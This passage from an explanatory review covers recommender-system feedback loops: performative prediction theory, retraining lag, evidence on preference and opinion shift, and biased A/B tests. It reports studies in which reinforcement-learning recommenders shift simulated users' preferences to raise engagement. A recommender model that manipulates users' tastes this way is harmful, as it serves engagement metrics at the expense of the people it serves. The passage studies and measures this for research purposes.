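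Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. By design, showing an article always increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article used the service less. Interests therefore drifted under ordinary training too. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the mix of readers faster and moved their interests faster and further. It caused more shift than ordinary training only when the model was right more than 60% of the time, and it caused less shift when the model was weaker.

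The attempted remedy was to rotate the copies through separate environments so that no copy benefited from changes it had caused. This brought results in the simple tests back close to normal but did not work well in the news recommender.

Operators do something similar to population-based training when they run A/B tests and keep the winner. Training a model only to predict the next click doesn't reward it for shaping users' tastes. But if one of two such models happens to shift tastes in a way that increases clicks within a month, it will have an advantage in a month-long test. This selection is far weaker than in the experiment, because companies compare a few versions rather than copying models over hundreds of rounds. A longer test gives changes in taste more time to affect the result, however often either model updates.

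### Planning for long-term engagement

Reinforcement learning can make the incentive explicit by training a recommender to maximize engagement over many steps. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared such a system with a myopic one, which maximizes only immediate engagement. The simulated users' preferences are directions on a circle, starting around 130 degrees. Users drift towards preferences that they expect the available content to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues also made users' choices less random near certain directions, so that a recommender could gain by moving users there.

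The reinforcement-learning system moved users strongly away from their starting preferences and gathered them in one region. The myopic system moved them the same way but less far.

Engagement alone can't reveal the difference, because it scores each item by the preferences the user has at the time. Carroll and colleagues therefore also scored the same choices by the user's starting preferences and by the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. They call preference shifts under random recommendations "natural". They also trained versions of both systems to do well on all three scores, which penalizes large shifts.

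| Recommender | By current preferences (engagement) | By starting preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but users' original selves would have found the content worthless on average. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe that loss as slight, though few companies would accept it willingly. Even the unpenalized myopic system had more engagement than the penalized reinforcement learning system.

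An operator who can't observe preferences would have to estimate these scores. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories to infer preferences from choices and predict how a new recommender would change them. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the worst one's total. When they trained an unpenalized system against this learned model, its true total across the three scores was 3.36, but the estimate was 7.17. For the penalized system, the true total was 15.52 and the estimate was 15.15. This check could help an operator compare two designs, but a good score wouldn't show that a design doesn't change users' tastes.

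Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulation is rewarded, so their results show what a planner may do if people can be influenced this way. The results provide little evidence of how easily people can be influenced.

### Evidence that people's preferences change

Recent experiments with people have mostly measured political attitudes, which are easier to survey than tastes in videos. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 participants on a site that looked like YouTube. In three of them, participants chose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, one group got three recommendations from the same side of the issue and one from the other, while a second group got two from each. The slanted recommendations changed what people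 watched and how long they stayed but barely changed their opinions. In the fourth experiment, participants were given increasingly extreme videos, and their opinions also changed little.

Sessions lasted 15 to 30 minutes, so the experiments can't rule out slow drift over months. If each exposure shifted interest as little as Jiang and colleagues assume, five videos would shift it by at most 0.05. An experiment this short could easily miss such a small change, even if the drift became large after a few hundred exposures.

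Longer exposure to the feed algorithm on X, formerly Twitter, did shift some users' political views. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Their party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not measurably change. Among people who already used the algorithmic feed, switching it off made no comparable difference.

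The effect may have lasted partly because of the accounts people followed. The algorithm led some users to follow conservative activists, and those users kept following them after it was turned off, so the activists' posts still appeared in their chronological feeds. The experiment is good evidence that a ranking system can change attitudes and that removing it doesn't necessarily change them back. But it compared a ranked feed with an unranked one, so it does not show whether retraining the model contributed to the effect.

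In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a randomized test in which a short-video platform temporarily boosted videos of celebrities telling people to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign, and engagement stayed higher for several weeks afterwards. They conclude that the platform had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos, learned this from the campaign and then showed them more. But the platform recorded what people watched, not whether they already liked such videos, and some may have acquired the taste from the campaign itself.

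Audits with artificial accounts avoid this ambiguity because the researchers decide what each account likes. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) reports that videos matching an account's assigned interests quickly grew to about 60% to 80% of its feed. Since those interests were fixed, the change must have come from the system. If a real person's feed changed as much, their interests might have changed too, but the feed alone wouldn't show whether they had.

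### Creators who follow the ranking

Creators have a more obvious reason than viewers to change, because their income can depend on how many people see their work. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) summarizes research in which some creators believed that ranking systems favour provocative material and changed what they made to suit. Such beliefs can shift creators' output even if they are wrong.

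Eilat and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Performative Recommendation*, model this as a loop with retraining. An operator trains a ranking model, creators alter their items to score better, users respond to the altered items, and the operator retrains on those responses. An item is a list of numbers *x* of length 1, and *v* is the average embedding, scaled to length 1, of the users who might see it. The creator's best move is to change the item to

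*x*′ = (*v* + 2*αx*) / |*v* + 2*αx*|,

where *α* is the cost of making changes.

Suppose a creator makes pure repair videos, (1, 0), for an audience that the model represents as wanting pure stunts, (0, 1). If the penalty for change is small, with *α* = 0.1, the next video is about (0.20, 0.98), which is nearly all stunts. With *α* = 2, it is about (0.97, 0.24), which is still mostly repair. Another creator with the same audience moves towards the same point because *v* is the same. Eilat and Rosenfeld prove that if two creators have identical audiences and there is no penalty for change, their items become identical whatever model the operator trains. If each creator has even one user the other lacks, a suitable model can push their items as far apart as possible.

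A test of the loop used 236 people's Yelp reviews of 1,520 restaurants and simulated how the restaurants would adapt over ten rounds of retraining. When restaurants could change easily (*α* = 0.1), training for accuracy alone reduced the diversity of each person's top ten by about 40%. Re-ranking the lists to avoid similar restaurants barely helped, because the restaurants had become alike.

A better method predicted how restaurants would respond to a new model and gave a higher reward to models expected to make the restaurants more varied. This kept diversity at or slightly above its original level and lowered a ranking score, where 1 is perfect, by at most 0.02. When the target for that score was 0.9, diversity doubled. When Eilat and Rosenfeld turned the reward off after five rounds, diversity fell at once.

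In the model, creators adapt exactly once each time the operator retrains the recommender, so it can't show the effect of retraining more often. Real creators need hours or weeks to make something new. If a platform updates its recommender every ten minutes, a creator who posts once a day gets 144 new versions between posts and can respond only to their combined effect. With faster updates, creators may learn sooner which formats do well, but they can't respond faster than they can make new work.

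*User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) models changes in both users' tastes and creators' content. Users' tastes shift towards content they like and away from content they dislike, while creators shift their content towards the tastes of users who like it and away from the tastes of those who don't. Lin and colleagues prove that if every creator always has some minimum chance of reaching every user, and neither tastes nor content change too fast, users and creators end up in either one cluster or two with opposite tastes.

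This conflicts with the advice to keep exploring at random, because random exploration gives every creator that minimum chance. In the model by Jiang and colleagues, random exposures spread small changes over many unconnected items. Here, each exposure pulls a user and a creator together or pushes them apart, so random contact draws separate communities into the same two camps. Lin and colleagues find that showing each user only the *k* most relevant creators can prevent this. With 100 creators and *k* = 5, up to 20 separate clusters can persist.

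Lin and colleagues' proof gives no useful estimate of how long polarization takes. It shows that some sequence of recommendations leads to two clusters, and that this sequence will eventually occur because it is always possible. With 100 users, each having at least a 1% chance of getting the required recommendation, the guaranteed probability of each step in the sequence is only 0.01<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>−200</sup>. Simulated systems did polarize, even without limits on how fast users and creators change, but Lin and colleagues leave the rate as an open question.

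## Working out when a shorter lag strengthens the loop

A shorter lag lets a feedback loop repeat more often, but each repetition may then be weaker. Performative prediction, a branch of learning theory, provides a way to work out which effect is larger.

### When repeated retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. A recommender's predictions do this because they determine what people see. Let θ be the model's weights and *D*(θ) the data users produce while the operator serves those weights. The operator fits new weights to *D*(θ), serves them, collects new data and repeats. A model is stable if retraining it on *D*(θ) gives back the same weights.

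Whether retraining reaches such a model depends on three quantities:

- Sensitivity, *ε*, limits how far the data move when the weights change: *W*(*D*(θ), *D*(θ′)) ≤ *ε*|θ − θ′|. Here *W* is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points would have to move to turn one dataset into the other.
- Smoothness, *β*, limits how abruptly the loss changes, where the loss is the error that training minimizes. If a data point or the weights change by some amount, the slope of the loss changes by at most *β* times that amount.
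- Strong convexity, *γ*, is the least curvature the loss can have. The loss must be shaped like a bowl at least as steep as *γ*θ²/2, so it has a single lowest point.

Suppose two models' weights differ by 1. The data they produce differ by at most *ε*, which changes the slope of the loss by at most *εβ*. If the loss is bowl-shaped with curvature *γ*, its lowest point moves by at most *εβ*/*γ*. When this factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. For example, if the factor is 0.8, at most 11% of the initial gap from the stable model remains after ten retrainings. Retraining may never settle if the factor is 1.2, and a gap that grew by the full factor each time would be 6.2 times as large after ten.

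*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that retraining is not guaranteed to settle if any of the three conditions fails. Large neural networks don't have bowl-shaped losses, so for a real recommender the theorem only indicates which factors matter.

### A loop that settles can still amplify

Suppose someone would watch 10 minutes of bicycle-repair videos a week without recommendations. For every minute of watching the model predicts, the feed shows enough of these videos to add 0.8 minutes. If the model first predicts 10 minutes, the person watches 18. After retraining, it predicts 18, and the person watches 24.4. With repeated retraining, the prediction approaches 50 minutes, because 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50.

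The 0.8 is the loop gain, which is how strongly a change in the model's outputs comes back as further change in the same direction. A gain *g* between 0 and 1 multiplies the original amount by 1/(1 − *g*), so a gain of 0.8 multiplies it by five and a gain of 0.9 by ten. Retraining more often would bring this viewer to the 50-minute total sooner, but it wouldn't raise that total.

Stability is therefore weak evidence that a model is good. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a stable model can even have the highest error of any available model, when each is tested on the data it would itself produce. Prediction error also doesn't measure whether the viewer is better off with 50 minutes than with 10.

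Data that the model didn't influence weaken the loop. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, prove that if a share *α* of the data comes from outside the loop, the factor per retraining falls to (1 − *α*)*εβ*/*γ*. A factor of 1.2 falls to 0.84 if 30% of the data come from elsewhere, and any share above a sixth brings it below 1. In the repair example, if a fifth of the records come from similar people who never use the feed and watch 10 minutes a week, the prediction settles at about 28 minutes instead of 50. The drawback is that outside data can drift for reasons unrelated to the model, which then has to adjust to those changes.

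### More frequent updates can each do less

The theorem is stated in terms of the number of retrainings, not hours. Retraining ten times as often runs the loop ten times as fast only if the operator refits the model completely each time and users respond fully in between.

Suppose early luck gives one of two equally good videos a small lead in predicted watching time, and each extra predicted minute leads to 1.2 extra minutes of watching. If the operator refits the model once a day on that day's data alone, the lead grows by 20% a day. If the operator refits it twice a day, each time on half a day's data, the lead is multiplied by 1.2 × 1.2 and grows by 44% a day, so halving the interval roughly doubles the daily growth in this example.

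In online training, by contrast, each example moves the model only a small part of the way towards the observed outcome. The table shows an illustrative calculation for the same two videos, each with 100 training examples a day. The trainer updates its weights on every example as it arrives, but viewers get recommendations based on the new weights only after the next delivery.

| Deliveries per day | Daily growth of the lead if each example closes 1% of the error | If each example closes 0.1% |
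|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7% | 1.90% |
| 2 | 16.4% | 1.96% |
| 10 | 20.9% | 2.01% |
| 100 | 22.1% | 2.02% |

Going from one delivery to two raises the growth by less than a third, and 100 deliveries don't quite double it, because each delivery contains less data and so moves the model less. Reducing the learning rate to a tenth slows growth far more than any change of interval in the table. At that lower rate the interval hardly matters, since even a full day of data barely changes the model.

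Keeping old data has a similar effect, because the latest batch counts for less each time the operator refits the model on all the data so far. After ten retrainings the lead is 1.75 times its original size, compared with 6.2 times when the operator uses only the latest batch. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that training on data from the last two deployments, instead of only the latest, guarantees that retraining settles even when the loop is up to about 15% stronger. With more than five deployments, the guarantee covers fewer cases than with one.

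In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) compare two delivery schedules. Under "greedy" deployment, the operator delivers new weights after every training example. Under "lazy" deployment, the operator trains on many examples between deliveries, increasing the number over time. They prove that both schedules reach the stable model if *εβ*/*γ* is below 1.

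In simulations, greedy deployment needed fewer examples than lazy deployment when the model had little influence on the data, and more when its influence was strong. In one simulation, loan applicants adjusted their details to suit a bank's model. There, with the model's influence set thousands of times above the level at which the proofs apply, lazy deployment did much better, and longer waits between deployments improved it further. Greedy deployment changes the data after every example when the model's influence is strong, so training has no stable data to fit.

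Mendler-Dünner and colleagues measured only the distance to the stable model, so this isn't necessarily a case against fast updating. By their measure, getting to 50 minutes faster in the repair example would count as a success.

A more recent result gives more reason for optimism about fast loops. An online training method has "no regret" if, over time, its average error is no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove that if an operator picks at random among all the models such a method has produced, the mixture is stable however users respond. They suggest that this explains why common training methods don't cause runaway loops.

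The explanation covers the model's predictions but not what happens to its users. The guarantee is only that no fixed model would have predicted the resulting data better on average. People's behaviour can depend on past recommendations in any way, so the guarantee would still hold if everyone's interests became extreme, provided the model predicted them well. The result for gradient descent, the standard training method, applies when the updated model is delivered after every example. Farina and Perdomo leave lazy deployment as an open question.

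Stability doesn't necessarily require frequent delivery either. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method that needs roughly *d* × log(1/*δ*) deliveries, where *d* is the number of weights and *δ* is the acceptable error. The method is intended for platforms that can deliver a new model only a few dozen times a year. But a recommender with a billion weights would need about a billion deliveries, ignoring the logarithm, which would take about 1,900 years at one a minute.

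### Users who respond gradually

All of these results except the no-regret one assume that people's behaviour depends only on the current model. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets it depend on past behaviour as well. If *ε* now limits the influence of both the model and past behaviour, retraining settles when *ε*(1 + *β*/*γ*) is below 1. In the repair example *β* equals *γ*, so the limit on *ε* falls from 1 to 0.5.

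In their example, behaviour in the next round is 1 + *ε* × (current behaviour) + *ε* × (prediction). Retraining sets the prediction equal to current behaviour, so any chance difference between two runs of the loop is multiplied by 2*ε* each round. At *ε* = 0.6 the factor is 1.2, so the difference grows each round. If people had no memory, the current behaviour term would drop out, the factor would be 0.6 and the loop would settle.

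A short test could easily miss this. If the operator raised the prediction by one minute and then left it alone, people would watch 0.6 minutes more in the first round, but the increase would build up to 0.6/(1 − 0.6), or 1.5 minutes. A one-round test would therefore show a gain safely below 1, even though the eventual gain is 1.5.

The same equation can show what happens when only the retraining interval changes. The table shows how large a chance difference of 1 becomes after ten rounds.

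| Retraining | *ε* = 0.6 | *ε* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 6.2 | 0.11 |
| Every five rounds | 2.1 | 0.45 |
| Only after round ten | 1.5 | 0.67 |

Frequent retraining makes the difference grow much faster at *ε* = 0.6 and disappear faster at *ε* = 0.4. In this example, the strength of people's response determines whether the difference grows or shrinks, and the retraining interval affects only how fast. For loops that do settle, Brown and colleagues likewise prove a faster rate for retraining every round than for waiting until behaviour has stopped changing.

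This model refits completely at every retraining, so the table probably exaggerates the effect for a system that trains in small steps. The model also measures time in rounds, each lasting as long as people take to respond noticeably. To compare a lag of a day with a lag of a minute, the model needs real units of time.

### Growth with a lag

The following model is an illustration, and its values are not measurements from any platform. Let *x* be how far interest in some topic is above its usual level. The system learns of that interest after a lag *L* and promotes the topic accordingly, which raises interest at a rate *k* times what the system knows:

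d*x*/d*t* = *k* × *x*(*t* − *L*).

If interest grows exponentially, as e<sup>*rt*</sup>, then substituting this into the equation gives

*r* = *k* × e<sup>−*rL*</sup>.

The growth rate *r* would equal *k* if there were no lag. A lag slows growth because the system responds to an earlier, lower level of interest. The table compares a slow process, such as a gradual change in people's tastes, with a fast one, such as a joke that spreads in an afternoon.

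| Lag | Slow process (*k* = 0.1 a day): growth rate per day | Slow process: doubling time | Fast process (*k* = 5 a day): growth rate per day | Fast process: doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.091 | 7.6 days | 1.33 | 12.5 hours |
| 45 minutes | 0.100 | 7.0 days | 4.36 | 3.8 hours |
| 1 minute | 0.100 | 6.9 days | 4.98 | 3.3 hours |

Cutting the lag from a day to a minute barely changes the slow process, which gets as far in 27 days as it otherwise would in 30. The same cut has a much larger effect on the fast process, where interest grows 146-fold in one day instead of almost fourfold.

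In this model, a lag adds at most 0.69 times its own length to each doubling, so a day's lag can add no more than about 17 hours. That matters a great deal for a trend that could double in three hours, but very little for a taste that takes ten weeks. Once the lag is short, cutting it further achieves little. Reducing it from a day to 45 minutes, the median that Yandex reports for Sona, gives the fast trend most of its extra speed. A further cut to one minute shortens the doubling time by only half an hour.

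Tencent's test of a 20-minute delay fits this pattern. The delay changed the share of videos less than an hour old, and these are among the few things on a platform for which 20 minutes is a long time.

The model leaves out limits on growth. A real trend stops growing when it has reached everyone who might like it or when it hits a limit set by the ranking rule, as in the earlier example of two equally good videos. A shorter lag brings a trend to its limit sooner without raising that limit, though it could change which of several trends gets there first.

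The model also assumes that *k* stays the same when the lag changes. If faster feedback made people respond more strongly, for instance because a feed that adapts at once keeps them watching longer, *k* would rise. The equation can't show whether that happens.

### Loops that correct themselves

In some loops, people respond to a prediction in ways that make it less accurate. Suppose a food-delivery app recommends restaurants by predicted delivery time. If it predicts that a restaurant will be quick, the restaurant gets many orders and its deliveries slow down. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use a similar example, in which a forecast of light traffic attracts drivers to a road.

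Suppose a forecast of delivery 5 minutes faster than usual attracts enough orders to make delivery 6 minutes slower than usual. If the operator refits the model completely, it predicts delivery 6 minutes slower, customers stay away, and delivery is 7.2 minutes faster than usual. The swings grow by 20% each time. If the operator moves the forecast only halfway towards the latest result, it goes from 5 minutes faster to 0.5 minutes slower, and then to 0.05 minutes faster. Smaller and more frequent updates stabilize a loop in which complete refits would produce ever larger swings.

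The factor *εβ*/*γ* measures only the size of the response, so it doesn't distinguish a loop that reinforces itself from one that corrects itself. An operator who knows only that the factor is 1.2 therefore can't tell whether smaller steps would help. Smaller steps fix the problem in the delivery example, but they only slow it down for the video with the lucky lead.

Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme case in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Retraining on only the latest data makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Farina and Perdomo show in *The Stability of Online Algorithms* that retraining on all the data so far brings the prediction ever closer to one half.

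Lag matters here too. Changing the sign in the growth model gives a correcting loop:

d*x*/d*t* = −*k* × *x*(*t* − *L*),

where *x* is now an error, such as how much the system overrates a video. This loop settles only if *k* × *L* is below π/2, or about 1.57, a standard result for equations of this kind.

At the limit, the error keeps swinging back and forth without growing or shrinking. If it follows cos(*ωt*), its slope is −*ω* sin(*ωt*), which must equal −*k* cos(*ωt* − *ωL*) to satisfy the equation. The two match when *ωL* = π/2 and *ω* = *k*, which gives *kL* = π/2. The lag is then a quarter of a full swing, so the correction is strongest when the error has already reached zero.

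With *k* = 5 a day, the loop settles if the lag is under about seven and a half hours. With a day's lag, the system would keep demoting an overrated video long after its score had become fair, then promote it too much, and each swing would be larger than the last. To avoid this with a day's lag, an operator would have to correct more gently, keeping *k* below 1.57 a day. With a 45-minute lag, *k* could be as high as 50 a day. A shorter lag speeds up fads, but it also makes it safe to correct mistakes quickly.

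This benefit doesn't extend to an underrated video that the system has stopped showing, since no new responses arrive.

### Fast rankings and slow opinions

De Pasquale and colleagues treat the recommender, its users and its creators as three linked systems. Each has an internal state, such as a person's opinion, and an output, such as a click, which becomes an input to the others. Engineers analyse thermostats and autopilots in the same way, and the method separates processes that run at different speeds.

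One of their examples gives an equation for the kind of drift that Pagan and colleagues simulated, and it shows that a loop can polarize people regardless of its lag. Each user has an opinion *x* between 0 and 1, which moves towards the recommended content *r*:

*x*<sub>t+1</sub> = (1 − *α*)*x*<sub>t</sub> + *αr*<sub>t</sub>.

The system shows content at 1 to anyone whose opinion is above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. With *α* = 0.1, a user who starts at 0.51 passes 0.9 after 16 steps, while one who starts at 0.49 falls below 0.1.

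If the system used each opinion from ten steps earlier, or never updated at all, it would make the same recommendations, because nobody ever crosses 0.5. The strength of the effect depends on *α* and the rule for choosing content, so an operator who wanted to weaken it would have to change the rule. De Pasquale and colleagues change it by showing random content some of the time. If a fifth of recommendations are random, the average recommendation for someone above 0.5 is 0.9 instead of 1, so their opinion tends to hover around 0.9. In their simulations of 100 users, more randomness reduced both polarization and engagement.

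They point out that a platform has to choose content within seconds or minutes, while opinions shift and creators give up over weeks or months. They therefore suggest a fast controller that adjusts the ranking towards a target, and a slower process that sets the target.

The fast controller makes sure that a group of items, such as videos by new creators, gets a minimum amount of exposure by a deadline. At each step it compares the group's exposure so far with its target for that point. If the group is behind, the controller adds a bonus to each item's score, equal to the shortfall times a constant called the gain. For example, if the group should have had 500 exposures by noon but has had 400, a gain of 0.001 adds 0.1 to each video's score. The bonus shrinks as the group catches up.

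This is a correcting loop, so it works best with fresh data. If the exposure counts arrived two hours late, the bonus would continue for two hours after the group had caught up. The controller needs up-to-date counts but not a freshly trained model, so an operator could run it every minute on top of a model that retrains once a day.

### Tests that change only the interval

A simulation by Brown and colleagues comes closest to testing these ideas, though it concerns loans. They made three copies of a dataset of 18,357 borrowers, each of whom could alter some details to look less risky. One copy formed a group that responded to the bank's current model, the second responded to the model from one round earlier, and the third to the model from two rounds earlier. The bank either retrained its model every round or waited until every third round, when all three groups had caught up. They ran the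 simulation for 300 rounds at each of three strengths of response.

Retraining every round always reached the stable model in fewer rounds than retraining every third round. At the two lower strengths, retraining every third round needed fewer retrainings, which would save computing costs. The schedule made little difference to accuracy at those strengths, but at the highest strength accuracy rose much more slowly with the longer interval.

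Brown and colleagues expected the longer retraining interval to be fairer to the slower groups. At the middle strength, over the first ten rounds, the quickest group got 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest when the bank retrained every round, and 2.09% more when it retrained every third round. They saw no clear advantage for either schedule.

The loan simulation isolates the interval, unlike the recommender simulations by Chaney and colleagues and by Noordeh and colleagues, but it doesn't measure anything like the variety of a feed or a change in taste. Tencent's live test also varied only the delay, but it tracked viewing and the freshness of videos. None of these studies changes the interval alone and then tracks diversity or preferences.

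Under the growth model, such a test should find that new videos and short-lived trends take over a feed faster with a delay of a few minutes than with a delay of an hour. But for a taste that takes ten weeks to double, an extra hour's delay would add at most 42 minutes to each doubling, far too little for any A/B test to detect. If a test found that an hour's delay noticeably slowed changes in people's lasting tastes, either those tastes change much faster than in the model or faster feedback makes people respond more strongly.

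## Measuring amplification on live platforms

An ordinary A/B test can miss most of a feedback loop's effect on real users. The test randomly assigns users to different versions of the system, but their responses usually go into one log that trains both versions.

### How shared training data hide a loop

Suppose bicycle-repair videos make up 10% of what an app shows, and the operator tests a new version that gives them a bonus. The bonus alone adds 5 percentage points. Training then adds another half a point for every point by which repair videos exceed 10% of the training data, so the loop gain is 0.5.

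If everyone got the new version, the share of repair videos would settle at 20%, with 5 points of the increase from the bonus and 5 from training on data in which the share is 10 points higher. In an A/B test that gives the new version to half the users and trains both versions on everyone's responses, repair videos settle at 15% of the data. Training on those 5 extra points raises the share by 2.5 points in both versions. The versions therefore differ by 5 points, which is the effect of the bonus without the loop.

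| Design | Repair videos in the training data | Shown by old version | Shown by new version | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data, half of users get the new version | 15% for both | 12.5% | 17.5% | 5 points |
| Pooled data, 1% of users get the new version | 10.1% for both | 10.05% | 15.05% | 5 points |
| Separate data for each version | 10% for old, 20% for new | 10% | 20% | 10 points |

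If the bonus is worth *b* and the gain is *g*, launching the new version changes the share by *b*/(1 − *g*), but the pooled test measures only *b*. At a gain of 0.8, the pooled test would measure a fifth of the true effect. An operator who ran the test both ways could estimate the gain from the ratio of the two results, which here gives 1 − 5/10 = 0.5.

Discarding the responses of users who get the trial version, as Yandex does with Sona, doesn't solve this. It keeps the old version at 10%, but the new version never trains on the data it creates, so it stays at 15%.

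*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem symbiosis bias and reports signs of it in a large commercial recommender. The operator had assigned whole countries either to a version that promoted recently published content or to the existing version. People in the untreated countries also began to engage more with recent content, although their algorithm had not changed. The increase was larger in untreated countries where, before the test, users had watched much of the same content as users in treated countries. Among the treated countries, overlap with other treated countries made almost no difference.

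This is some of the most direct field evidence that one group's behaviour affects another group's recommendations through training data. It is still a correlation, based on comparing each country before and during the test, and Brennan and colleagues don't consider it fully rigorous. The two versions also shared popularity counts, which could have caused part of the effect without any change in the weights.

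### Splitting the data along with the users

The simplest remedy is to train each version only on responses from its own users, but each model then has less data, which can introduce a new error. If the new version gets 10% of users, it trains on 10% of the data it would have after a launch, while the old version keeps 90%. The new version may lose the test for that reason alone. Brennan and colleagues describe a fix in which the operator compares two equal groups, say 10% of users each, and leaves out the other 80%. Both models are then short of data, though the shortage may still affect one design more than the other.

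The operator can also divide the videos, so that each group of users sees only its own half of the catalogue. That blocks further leaks but gives each version less to recommend. Assigning all the users in a cluster of similar users to the same version, as the country test did, uses all the data and works well if the clusters have little in common.

Brennan and colleagues compared these designs on four algorithms, using simulations based on the one by Chaney and colleagues. In some pooled tests, the measured rate at which users accepted an algorithm's recommendations was nearly ten times the true rate. Dividing both users and videos removed the most error in their main comparison, and clustering removed the least. But clustering did not introduce errors in the opposite direction, as the other designs sometimes did.

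### Weighting the pooled data

In *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, Si (2023) proposes keeping the pooled log but weighting its records differently for each model. A separate classifier estimates *q*, the probability that a record with given features came from the new version's group. If *p* is the share of users in that group, each record gets weight *q*/*p* when training the new version and (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) when training the old one.

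Suppose each version makes 100 recommendations. The old one shows 20 long videos and 80 short ones, and the new one shows 40 long and 60 short. The pooled log has 60 long videos, two-thirds of them from the new version, and 140 short ones, 43% of them from the new version. With *p* = 0.5, each long video counts 1.33 times for the new version and each short one 0.86 times, so the weighted log contains 80 long videos and 120 short ones. Long videos make up 40% of the weighted log, as they do in the new version's own data, but the model has learned from 200 records instead of 100.

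Si tested the method in a simulated video app that ranked videos by a weighted sum of predicted watch time and the predicted chance of finishing. The two versions differed only in the weight on finishing, 10 in one and 9 in the other. Si ran each test 100 times, with 1.28 million users per run. The table shows the errors in the estimated effect on the share of short videos. The last column comes from tests in which the two versions were identical, so a sound method should find a difference in only about 5% of runs.

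| Training during the test | Average error (points) | Spread between runs (points) | False alarms with identical versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 1.8 | 0.2 | 4% |
| No training, both models frozen | 1.1 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Separate data | −0.3 | 1.5 | 94% |
| Weighted data | 0.2 | 0.4 | 45% |

Two copies of the same system, trained on separate data, drifted so far apart that the standard test nearly always gave a false positive. This matters to anyone trying to measure a feedback loop. The test treats each user as an independent observation, but all users in a group depend on one model, so a chance event early in its training affects them all. Adding users doesn't help much if each group still has only one model.

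An operator could instead train several separate copies of each version and check whether the two versions differ by more than copies of the same version do. A large spread among copies of the same version would also suggest a strongly reinforcing loop, since such a loop should turn small accidental differences into large ones.

Weighting needs less data than splitting, but it requires estimating *q* well and training two models. Its false alarm rates were closer to normal for watching time (9%) and finishing rates (11%). When only 20% of users got the new version, its average error on short videos stayed at 0.2 points, while using separate data gave an error of −1.9 points.

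### When a pooled test picks the wrong version

Underestimating the difference between two versions may not matter if the test still identifies the better one. In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) work out when that happens.

A greedy recommender always shows whatever has the best record so far, so it may never return to a good video that had an unlucky start. When it runs alone, its total loss compared with always showing the best video grows in proportion to time. But if it shares data with a system that keeps trying other videos, it gets data on the good video without having to show any bad ones itself. Li and colleagues prove that its expected total loss then stays below a fixed limit, however long the test runs. The greedy version therefore wins the A/B test but does worse after launch, because no other system is exploring for it.

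Pooling the data can make the worse version win if its flaw is exploring too little, but not if its flaw is exploring too much. A pooled test therefore favours the kind of system most likely to lock in its own early mistakes.

Li and colleagues suggest a check that fits the usual practice of launching in stages. The operator gradually increases the share of traffic given to the version that appears to have won the test, and tracks the average result for all users. If that average falls as the share rises, that version is probably the wrong choice.

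Alternating the whole platform between two versions avoids sharing data between simultaneous groups, but effects from one period carry over into the next. Someone may buy a product on Tuesday because the other version recommended it on Monday.

### What personalization did on Spotify

Most published field experiments compare a recommender's effects on people with those of a different recommender or none. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), Holtz, Carterette and colleagues report one of the largest, with 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, the app's home screen offered each of them ten podcasts. One group got podcasts that a neural network had picked based on their music history, and the other got the most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country.

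Personal recommendations raised the number of podcasts played per thousand users by 29%, from about 77 to 99, but lowered the average variety within a person's listening by 11.5%. Holtz and colleagues measured variety by entropy, −Σ*s* ln *s*, where *s* is the share of a person's listening in each category. Someone who splits their time equally between comedy and news scores 0.69, and someone who plays only comedy scores 0. Listeners' mixes of categories also became about 6% more different from one another.

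The entropy comparison covers only people who played at least one podcast. Because more people did so when they received personal recommendations, the groups were no longer strictly comparable. Holtz and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect on people who would have listened with or without personal recommendations, and found a similar drop.

The increase in differences between people is the opposite of the homogenization in the simulations. But much of it could result from the experiment's design, since everyone in the comparison group with the same age band, gender and country saw the same ten podcasts. Compared with less uniform recommendations, personal ones might not have increased the differences.

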